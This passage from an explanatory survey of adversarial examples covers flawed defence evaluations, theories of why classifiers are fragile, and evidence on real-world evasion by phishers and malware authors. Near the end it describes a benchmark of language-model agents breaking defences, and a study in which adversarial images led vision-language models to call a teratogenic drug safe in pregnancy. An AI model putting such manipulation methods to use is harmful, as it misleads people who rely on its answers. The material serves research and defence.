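The fourth defence makes a classifier more confident in the label it has already chosen. This flattens the scores that many attacks rely on, but it doesn't change the label or move the decision boundary, so the defence could not have worked even in principle. When Croce and colleagues ran RayS, an attack that needs only the label, accuracy was 66.6 per cent both with and without the defence.

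The way AutoAttack returns images had inflated some of the other figures. Several developers attacked the network alone and then tested the full defence on the resulting images. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if its attack fails or the model was already wrong. The network underlying the first defence in the table withstood AutoAttack on 53.9 per cent of images, so more than half of the "attacked" images were unchanged. When the re-testers ran the full defence on the images AutoAttack returned, it scored 60.9 per cent. The score fell to 52.2 per cent when they instead used APGD, set to return its strongest perturbation even if it hadn't fooled the network.

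### Checks that expose a weak attack

The simplest check is to double the number of attack steps. If accuracy falls, the attack had not converged, as with the ensemble above. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. They see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000. Plotting the loss along a few directions, as Tramèr and colleagues did for k-WTA, can show why an attack has stalled.

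A tester can also make the task easier until the attack should succeed. For a randomised defence, this means fixing the random numbers. If the attack still fails, something other than randomness is stopping it, probably a flaw in the attack. Another check is to run a new attack on a model that others have already broken, or on one deliberately built to be vulnerable.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) turns this idea into a unit test, a small test with a known right answer. It works on one image at a time:

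1. Keep the defended network's feature extractor and replace its last layer with a new one that has only two labels.
2. Fit the new layer so that samples well inside the budget around the image get one label and selected samples at its edge get the other. The tester now knows that an adversarial example exists.
3. Run the attack and see whether it finds one.
4. Run a random search as well, to make sure that the task isn't trivial.

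If the attack succeeds for 40 of 100 images and random search for 5, the attack has missed 60 adversarial examples known to exist, so its failure against the real defence is very weak evidence that the defence works. A second version of the test, for detectors, reverses the detector's output so that the attack has to find inputs the original detector would flag. An attack that passes the test may still be too weak, because the planted examples may be easier to find than the real ones.

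A different check can catch errors in the test code. The tester saves every attacked image to disk, and a separate short script loads the images, measures their distance from the originals and runs the complete defence on them again. Such a script would have caught the error that let perturbations grow to many times the budget in the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It would also have shown that many of AutoAttack's images were identical to the originals. Carlini and colleagues ask developers to release their trained models and a one-line command that runs the whole defence on an input, which makes this check easy for outsiders. Some of these researchers had spent five times as long rebuilding the defences from the 2018 conference as attacking them.

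Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, because some useless defences would satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences known at the time did not.

### The limits of a fixed test

A fixed set of attacks makes results comparable and stops developers from choosing weak settings. But developers can tune a defence, knowingly or not, until it passes. Tramèr and colleagues state this as an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust.

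AutoAttack had been run on four of their thirteen defences. It only partly succeeded against two of them, while their own attacks broke both completely. k-WTA appears to be one of the two, with 18.50 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and 0.16 per cent under the attack described above. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to detectors, because its losses don't include whether an input triggers an alarm. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, recommend it as a minimum test, and a high score under it is good evidence of robustness mainly for ordinary networks with usable gradients.

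### Measuring the whole curve

AutoAttack also tests only one perturbation budget at a time. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by their accuracy over all budgets. They use the combination of attacks described earlier to look for the smallest perturbation of each image that fools the model. One set of runs then gives the accuracy at every budget, because the model counts as correct on an image at any budget smaller than the smallest perturbation found for it.

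Take two models and three images, with the smallest perturbations in units of 1/255.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 12/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 9 | 3 | 67% | 0% | 7 |
| Model B | 6 | 7 | 20 | 33% | 33% | 11 |
| Best of either | 9 | 9 | 20 | 100% | 33% | 12.7 |

Model A is more accurate than model B at the usual budget but less accurate at the larger one. The average in the last column equals the area under the accuracy curve. Scionis and colleagues divide a model's area by the area obtained by choosing the best model for each image, and call the result the Defense Optimality Index. Model A scores 7/12.7 = 0.55 and model B scores 0.87.

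The ranking of real models depended heavily on the choice of budget. As the L2 budget varied, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. The ranking also depended on the norm. The model that came first under L∞ came 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. A model trained for L1 came first under L1 and 16th under L∞.

A single image that withstands a large perturbation can also bias the index. Model B owes its high score to one image that withstands a perturbation of 20/255, which may be large enough to change what people see. Scionis and colleagues accept that an average doesn't show where on the curve a model is strong, and advise users to look at the part that matters to them, so the curve is more useful than the single number. At the standard L∞ budget, AutoAttack was still stronger than their largest combination of attacks, by 0.2 points on average. A more serious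 limit is that all their attacks use gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients would get a misleadingly good curve.

### Which defences get re-tested

The failure of all thirteen defences in the 2020 study doesn't mean that all defences fail. Tramèr and colleagues searched three leading conferences for papers that each illustrated a different idea, and left out those they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, says that the thirteen "looked interesting". The team reported every defence it selected, so it didn't hide any failed attacks. But researchers who look for defences to break will naturally pick unusual designs, and they seldom write about another variant of adversarial training.

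Croce and Hein tested a broader sample and found milder results. AutoAttack lowered the scores of 13 of the 49 models without randomness (27 per cent) by more than 10 points, and most of the others lost only a few points. This share isn't a failure rate for defences in general either, because many of the models were variants of adversarial training, some developers never sent their models, and AutoAttack misses weaknesses that a tailored attack would find.

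Most defences never face an independent attack, so a defence may remain unbroken only because nobody has tried to break it. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that one re-evaluation appeared for every ten defence papers.

Carlini gives three reasons why weak tests pass. Testing is hard, especially for people trained in machine learning rather than security. Each of the main conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers, too many for the few reviewers who know how to check the tests. And a developer who has spent six months on a defence gains nothing by breaking it, because the result would be hard to publish. He adds that reviewers tend to reject papers that make modest claims under a restricted threat model, which pushes developers towards claims that are probably false.

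### Letting language models run the attacks

Automating the attacks could ease the shortage of expert testers. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests how well language-model agents can do this. The agent receives a paper describing a defence, along with the defence's code, and has to produce adversarial images. The benchmark then runs the defence on those images and measures its accuracy, rather than relying on the agent's own report of success.

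Finding usable defences was difficult. An automatic search of ten years of papers produced 1,652 candidates, of which 211 were certainly defences, had public code and differed enough from one another. The team could run the code from only 46 of these papers, which gave 51 implementations. The rest failed mostly because they needed outdated software or lacked instructions. The team also added 24 defences from a self-study course that rewrites real defences as clear exercises.

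A later version, presented at a conference by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, added newer models and combinations of agents.

| Version and agent | Exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Preprint, best agent on research code | 54% | 21% |
| Conference, Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Conference, strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

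Individual agents improved less on research code than the rise from 21 to 37 per cent suggests. The best result for a single agent in the table rose from 21 to 30 per cent. The rest of the gain came from combining agents, which helps for the same reason that combining attacks does.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many defences in research code. The difficulty therefore seems to lie more in working with untidy code than in knowing which attack to use. In the preprint's tests, giving an agent the published paper describing a successful attack on a defence hardly improved its success, which supports this reading and makes it less likely that the agents succeeded by remembering published attacks.

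An agent's success doesn't prove that the original defence is broken, since the team sometimes had to simplify a defence or guess its settings. An agent's failure is even weaker evidence that a defence works, for the same reasons as any other failed attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 date from 2024 and 2025, and agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so current ones would probably break a larger share of the defences.

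## Why defending is harder than attacking

Nearly every model that researchers have attacked has adversarial examples, and most attempts to remove them have failed. These two facts need separate explanations, because a model could be fragile for a reason that a defender can fix, and a defender could lose to a well-informed attacker even if the model had only a few weak points. Flawed tests explain why so many bad defences seemed to work, but not why effective ones are so rare.

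### Linearity and tilted boundaries

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to linearity, because the total effect of many tiny changes on a linear model grows with the number of inputs. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reply that the model's score also grows with the number of inputs, so the attacker's effect stays the same relative to the score. They enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each size. Fooling each classifier on 99 per cent of the digits took a perturbation of L2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. People can easily see changes of that size, so linearity alone doesn't explain why invisible changes fool deep networks.

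Their own explanation is that the decision boundary can lie very close to the data without causing any ordinary errors. Suppose the examples of one class have the features (1, 0) and those of the other (−1, 0). The score x₁ + kx₂ classifies both correctly whatever k is, because the second feature never varies. But the distance from each example to the boundary is

1 / √(1 + k²),

which is 1 for k = 0 and only 0.1 for k = 10. Training can tilt the boundary in this way without losing accuracy. In linear models, Tanay and Griffin prevented the strongest tilts with regularisation, which penalises large weights. Deep networks have not proved so easy to repair. Goodfellow and colleagues found that general-purpose methods such as dropout and pretraining did not make them much less vulnerable.

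Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, traces part of the problem to the last layer, which multiplies the network's features by weights. A network that compared the features' distances from the centre of each class kept more accuracy under the APGD attack but was worse at telling similar classes apart. Wang's theory doesn't fully explain this result, because it concerns the relative change in a single class's score, while the label depends on which class scores higher. Comparing distances to two centres also gives a flat boundary between the classes, just as multiplying by weights does.

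### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are fragile because they learn real patterns that people don't use. For two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they call a function f of the input a useful feature if it goes with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0.

It is robustly useful if this still holds after the attacker's worst permitted change:

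E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, including those that an attacker can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick a new label at random, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Store the perturbed image under the label "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
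4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, but the network trained on it classified 63.3 per cent of the real test images correctly. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of cats. In a harsher version, all the images of a class got the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They also repeated a 2019 objection by Nakkiran, who had built perturbations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way.

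| New labels | Ilyas and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues, perturbations that don't transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.3% | 62.0% | 11.3% |
| The same wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 33.4% | 7.8% |

Guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy, so networks learn essentially nothing from the perturbations in the last column. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit faults in a single network rather than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility.

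To find out how common such faults are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each network from different random starting points. They counted an attack as exploiting a fault if it fooled the original network but changed the copies' outputs by less than 5 per cent of the usual difference between the two classes. On an ordinary network, 51.4 per cent of successful attacks met this criterion at a budget of 1/255, but only 0.1 per cent did at 8/255. On an adversarially trained network, 26.1 per cent still did at 8/255. Fragile features thus seem to account for nearly all attacks on ordinary networks at the usual budget. However, the method can't distinguish a pattern in the data from a fault that all networks of the same design share.

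Removing fragile features from the training data is not enough to make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that a robust network uses, and ordinary training on them gave some robustness. But in Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained this way still learned fragile features. It kept 42.2 per cent accuracy at a perturbation size of 3/255 but only 2.0 per cent at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6 per cent.

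Ilyas and colleagues call these features incomprehensible to people, which may be too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did much better than chance, although choosing from a list is easier than seeing the pattern unprompted.

### The geometry of high-dimensional data

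In another group of theories, adversarial examples result from the number of dimensions, whatever the model has learned. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points. PGD still found misclassified points on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

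They proved that if a model gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions. For n = 500, an error rate of 1 per cent allows a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million allows only 0.21. The defender has to make the model 10,000 times more accurate to double the distance.

The theorem assumes data spread evenly over a sphere and a model that makes some errors. It doesn't apply to a model without errors, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect robust classifier for these spheres. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. A classifier can therefore identify a new point's sphere by checking whether the point has many neighbours within a distance slightly above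 1.41, and a small perturbation doesn't change the result.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that covers even perfect classifiers. It assumes inputs between 0 and 1 and a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible inputs. With a later correction to the exponent, a random member of that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε with probability at least

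1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

U is the class's highest density relative to an even spread over all possible inputs. If U and ε are both 1, the probability is over 99 per cent. On a small CIFAR image, an ε of 1 means changing each value by less than five brightness steps. The same formula applies for L∞, but at ε = 8/255 it gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

Real images are far from evenly spread. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, who made the correction, estimated the volume that image classes occupy. For 32-by-32-pixel photographs of vegetable seeds, it was about e^(−0.8n), where n is the number of values in an image. U is then at least e^(0.8n), and the formula guarantees adversarial examples only for changes of about half the full brightness range, enough to turn any picture grey.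 The guarantee was even weaker at higher resolutions. The estimates rely on tens of thousands of artificially varied copies of the images, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.

According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, Pal and colleagues showed that a robust classifier exists if each class is confined to a small volume and the classes are far enough apart. Nobody can yet check whether classes of real images are that far apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style survey, describes the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry rather than a proof that robust image classifiers are impossible.

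Input dimension matters in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 networks trained on the same pictures at different resolutions. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the seed images, the typical change per value needed to fool it on 90 per cent of images fell from 4.0 brightness steps at 64 by 64 pixels to 1.7 at 400 by 400. They conclude that attacks become easier as resolution rises, but this depends on the measure, because the total L2 length of the perturbation rose from about 1.7 to 4.6.

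In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the images that a network assigns to a class instead of the images that really belong to it. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network was at least 90 per cent confident of a class. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas real images of a class varied in about 10 to 20. If the images that a network accepts as cats fill almost the whole space, every image of a dog is close to one of them. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had class regions with fewer dimensions, but even the best had about 250.

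The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the measurement partly reflects how easy the network is to fool. Noise needs only a tiny adjustment to fool a fragile network, so the final images stay close to their random starting points, which vary in every direction.

### Too little data or too much computation

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites two further explanations. Schmidt and colleagues showed that learning a robust classifier can require far more examples than learning an accurate one, and Bubeck and colleagues found cases where it requires far more computation.

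A small calculation shows why data is needed. Suppose each input has 40,000 independent features. Each feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 10. The learner flips the sign of every feature in the second class's examples, averages all the training examples, and uses the averages as the weights of a linear model. The attacker can change each feature by 0.5.

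| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With one training example, the weights are mostly noise. The noise largely cancels on clean inputs, but the attacker can exploit every weight, including those with the wrong sign.

Gilmer and colleagues saw the same effect on their spheres. A simple network whose boundary is an ellipsoid learned the perfect solution from an unlimited supply of points. When trained on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong along 325 of the 500 axes. The gains from adding synthetic images to adversarial training fit this explanation, although real images are neither spheres nor independent features. The explanation is probably incomplete, since Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts a ceiling near 90 per cent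 even with unlimited data.

Even with enough data, finding a robust classifier may take too much computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and there are enough examples to identify it, but no "statistical-query" algorithm can find it efficiently. Statistical-query algorithms learn only from averages over the data. Nobody has shown that image recognition is one of these problems.

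### When accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple model in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y 95 per cent of the time and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = 3/√d. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03.

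A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, which cuts accuracy to 0.1 per cent. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without the attack.

No other classifier avoids the conflict. Let δ be the clean error rate. The first feature is wrong for 5 per cent of inputs, so the classifier can fail on at most a share δ/0.05 of these. After the attack, an input whose first feature is right looks exactly like one of these difficult inputs from the other class. The classifier can then give the original label only as often as it fails on the difficult inputs, which limits robust accuracy to

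0.95 × δ / 0.05 = 19δ.

A clean accuracy of 99 per cent therefore allows at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and 96 per cent allows at most 76.

One reply is that the definition of an adversarial example is wrong. Inputs with the weak features that the attack produces almost always belong to the other class, so the classifier is right to change its answer. If an answer counts as wrong only when it differs from the true label of the altered input, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples and the conflict disappears. For images, this reply works only where the perturbation changes what people see, as it did in some of the pictures Bartoldson and colleagues checked.

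Definitions of robustness can also create a conflict with accuracy that has little to do with attacks. In *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026), a perturbation reverses more than half of a model's answers, so a more accurate model does worse. For example, if there are two labels and the perturbation reverses 60 per cent of answers at random, a model with 90 per cent clean accuracy scores 42 per cent, and one with 99 per cent scores 40.2 per cent. The less accurate model scores higher because reversing its wrong answers makes them right, whereas a real attacker would leave wrong answers alone.

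More data doesn't remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness in Tsipras and colleagues' model, because the first feature is wrong 5 per cent of the time however many examples the learner sees. The conflict disappears if that feature is always right. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar setting in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but only robust training finds it. Whether the conflict is unavoidable for real images therefore depends on whether their robust features are sufficient for full accuracy. Human vision suggests that they may be, but Tsipras and colleagues point out that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features. The measured loss of accuracy from adversarial training is compatible with either possibility.

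### The attacker moves second

Even if a robust classifier exists, the defender must commit to a model before the attacker chooses a perturbation. Suppose the defender has two models and the attacker has two perturbations.

| Accuracy | Perturbation 1 | Perturbation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 20% |
| Model B | 20% | 90% |

If the defender commits first, the attacker picks the matching perturbation and accuracy is 20 per cent. If the attacker had to commit first, it would be 90. A defender who secretly picks a model at random for each input gets 55 per cent. In general, for any set of models θ and perturbations δ,

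max over θ of [ min over δ of accuracy ] ≤ min over δ of [ max over θ of accuracy ],

so moving second never hurts.

The defender also has to cover every permitted change, while the attacker needs only one that works. At a budget of 8/255, each value in a CIFAR image can take up to 17 brightness levels, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible images around one original. No defender can test them all, and a certificate covers them all only with considerable drawbacks.

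Adversarial training reduces the disadvantage of moving first, though imperfectly, by attacking the network during training. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the sign function in FGSM has no useful derivative, so the network learns from the current attack, but training doesn't account for how the attack will change when the network's weights do. Even so, adversarially trained networks have held up well against later attacks, so a defender who moves first can still succeed after solving most of the attacker's problem during training.

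### Malware, patient records and secrecy

Limits on what the attacker may change can make defending much easier. A monotonic malware detector protects against every possible addition to a program, but not against removals, and it loses some accuracy. Retraining on adversarial examples gives no such guarantee, and McFadden and colleagues' attack usually succeeded when it could add pieces of benign code that the defender had left out of the retraining. The attack also did far better when it could train against the retrained detectors than when it kept a fixed policy, which shows the advantage of adapting to a defence already in place.

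A defender can sometimes test every small change to a coded patient record, which isn't possible with images. If a record has 100 codes and each has ten plausible substitutes, there are only 1,000 ways to replace one code, and a computer can try them all to prove whether any changes the prediction. There are 495,000 ways to replace two codes, which is still feasible to check for important cases, but about 7.5 trillion ways to replace five, which is too many. Laboratory values can't be checked this way because an attacker can change hundreds of numbers by any small amount. Even for codes, the limit to plausible substitutes protects a hospital only if its software enforces it, and published attacks have passed numerical similarity checks with changes that a doctor would question.

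Keeping a model secret could stop attackers from adapting their attacks to its defences. In *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning*, written for a university course, Kotyan (2023) treats white-box attacks as mainly of academic use because outsiders seldom know the model. But secrecy gives only partial protection, because transfer attacks work without access to the model.

Limiting queries helps against attacks that need many of them. The early video attacks that used only the model's output label typically needed thousands, so a service that allowed 100 would stop most of them. The same limit would hardly affect McFadden and colleagues' malware attack, which needed fewer than ten on average, and it does nothing against a transfer attack that works on the first attempt. Someone who submits false insurance claims may be in a weaker position than either of these attackers, if each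 rejected claim leads the insurer to examine the next one more closely.

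## Whether real attackers use these methods

Criminals routinely evade machine-learning systems, but there is hardly any evidence that they use gradients to do it. Sceptics conclude that much of the research addresses a threat that no real attacker poses. Others reply that attackers will adopt these methods once they are more profitable than the alternatives, and a 2026 study of commercial AI models suggests that for some purposes they might already be.

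### Cheaper ways to get the same result

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined the scenarios that defence papers use to justify small perturbation budgets. In each scenario, they found that the attacker had an easier option.

| Attacker's aim | Attack in the research | Easier option |
|---|---|---|
| Make a self-driving car miss a stop sign | Subtle changes to the sign | Put a bag over the sign or knock it down |
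| Avoid a traffic camera | A perturbed number plate | Cover the plate or make it unreadable |
| Cash a cheque for too much | Perturbed handwriting | Ordinary forgery, which may also fool a bank teller |
| Get past face recognition and a guard | Patterned glasses | A disguise that fools the guard as well |

Knocking down a stop sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind.

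Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system that attackers could fool only with a change nobody can see, and found none. An invisible change can help attackers deny what they did or keep doing it for longer, but if it fails they can try a visible one. For example, people who illegally stream boxing matches evade copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers accept the changes because they want to see the match.

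An attacker can also submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier, so its value depends on how common other attacks are. If a share q of all inputs are adversarial examples within the budget, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy.

The record robust CIFAR-10 model scores 93.68 per cent on clean images and 73.71 per cent under attack. It is more accurate overall than an ordinary model that scores 99 per cent and 0 only if q is above about 6.7 per cent. Gilmer and colleagues give a similar break-even point of 7.1 per cent for another defence. Goodfellow disagreed with the rest of the team about how much ordinary errors matter. An attacker can produce adversarial errors reliably and reuse them against other models, which is rarely true of chance mistakes. The formula also treats all errors as equally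 harmful, although a missed piece of malware may do far more harm than a false alarm.

Testing a defence only against small changes can also give a false idea of what it protects against. Gilmer and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to be robust. They changed only the background of each image, with no limit on how much. The digits stayed readable, but accuracy fell to zero. Drawing random lines across the image also fooled the classifier, with a median of six queries and no knowledge of the model.

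Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) came to a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, after having full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They judged unsophisticated attacks to be more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. Many weaknesses were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more robust would not have fixed them. Even attackers who knew every component seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so there is good reason to cut off users who submit several suspicious inputs.

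### What phishers and spammers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) provides the best count of real evasion tactics. The count is based on the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers, for example to recognise logos, and passes pages it cannot classify confidently to human analysts. In July 2022 there were 9,174 such pages related to the 40 most commonly imitated domains.

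Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these pages until they found 100 that might be adversarial. The other pages were unlike the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. The table counts the tactics in the 100 pages, some of which used more than one.

| Tactic | Pages | Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in another style | 25 | Stretched logo | 11 |
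| Blurred logo | 23 | Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Cropping | 20 | Patterned background | 8 |
| No company name | 16 | Disguised login words | 6 |
| No logo | 13 | Masking | 3 |
| Different logo | 12 | | |

None of these tactics requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used some of them against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that a screenshot can't prove how the attacker made the page. The sample also leaves out every page that the detector confidently classified as harmless, which is where the most successful gradient attacks would be. The count shows that simple tactics are common and partly effective, but it doesn't rule out that attackers also used gradients.

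Phishers can also stop a detector from seeing the page, and a more robust image classifier would not help against this. *CrawlPhish*, an analysis of 112,005 phishing sites from 2018 and 2019, found that 35,067 of them (31 per cent) used scripts in the visitor's browser to hinder automated checks. The share rose from 23 to 34 per cent during the study.

Spammers on Facebook have to get past more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a system that checks first for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity, and finally examines the post's content. An attack that needs thousands of quick queries would probably fail at the first check. Blocked users don't learn which check caught them, and the same post can get different responses at different times. A single spam post earns very little, so most spammers have to post in bulk, which makes them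 easier to catch. A patient attacker who posts rarely has a better chance of reaching the content classifier.

### Evasion contests

Contests show how skilled people try to fool a detector. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, entrants altered ten phishing pages without changing how the pages looked, and could see the scores from seven detectors. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they made.

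| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 42 |
| Second | 343 | 41 |
| Third | 608 | 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | 42 |

The winners, two researchers from the security company Kaspersky, relied on their knowledge of how web pages work. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished a month earlier. The fourth team probably automated its attack, which took many more queries but perhaps less human work. Research papers usually measure an attacker's effort by counting queries, which leaves out human work. The finishing dates don't measure effort well either, because some teams may have waited to see their rivals' scores.

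A 2020 malware-detection contest had separate rounds for defenders and attackers. Each detector had to catch at least 90 per cent of malware and flag at most 1 per cent of harmless programs. Attackers then received 50 malicious programs to disguise. The best detector stopped 77 per cent of the disguised programs that entrants submitted, but the winning attackers got all 50 past every detector. They used a simple, well-known kind of disguise instead of an attack algorithm.

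Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the antivirus company Sophos, explained in a 2022 online discussion why adversarial examples were not a priority there. Berlin argued that computing one takes little effort, but building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no common trace takes much more. Berlin expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale. Biggio replied that the research was meant to expose insecure models, not to defeat a whole antivirus product. Both can be right, since Berlin was thinking of mass attacks and many papers assume an attacker who quietly goes after one target. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that a defender can collect examples of a fixed attack and train on them, at least until the attacker adapts.

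Attackers can exploit the same weaknesses by guessing as by computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) therefore also considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best. Random choices succeeded more than half the time in McFadden and colleagues' Android tests, so a detector can be highly vulnerable even if attackers never compute gradients.

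### Incident records and surveys

Public records contain few clear cases of attackers using these methods. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated their observation that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

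But these records would probably miss most successful attacks. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine collections of AI incidents, with counts updated to July 2026. The largest, run by the OECD, has more than 16,600 entries. Few of the collections cover AI security, and most rely on media reports. When spam or malware gets through, the victim usually can't tell whether the attacker computed a perturbation, and the failure is unlikely to make the news.

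Smaller collections look more closely at security. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, gathered 32 AI security incidents and found many came from neglecting ordinary security practice. Cases described as "real-world" may not involve criminals. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), which reviews cases drawn mainly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE, has a category for attacks that academics carried out without malice, sometimes against working products.

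Surveys show that companies have given these attacks low priority. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies in 2020 and found that most did not know how to respond to attacks on their models and worried mainly about tampering with training data. One response, quoted in *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022), was that the subject "looks futuristic". When another team asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures in 2022, the general reaction was "Why do so?" In another survey that year, about a third of developers felt insecure about such attacks, but most did not know how to protect their systems. These answers are weak evidence of how often attacks happen, because a company that doesn't look for them is unlikely to notice any. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that 30 per cent of cyberattacks would involve adversarial examples, stolen models or poisoned training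 data by 2022, but nothing in the incident records supports this.

### Pictures that people and AI models see differently

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, agree that simpler tricks usually worked just as well in the older scenarios. They argue that vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have changed this. People now ask these models whether a news photograph is genuine or which product to buy. On the social network X, users can ask the AI model Grok such questions in public, where others read its answers.

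The attacker supplies a picture that the model interprets differently from a person. The model's answer fits its own interpretation, but the person assumes it describes the picture on the screen. In one test, the picture showed an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, but the attack made it resemble a prenatal supplement to the models. Five of the six models tested with repeated queries described the drug as safe in pregnancy every time. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent this, because the model detects nothing harmful.

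An attacker who fully controls the images a model receives still can't make it tell every lie. If a user asks who died today, no image can make an honest model with access to the news name someone who is alive. An attacker who also chooses the question can get around this limit by asking something vaguer.

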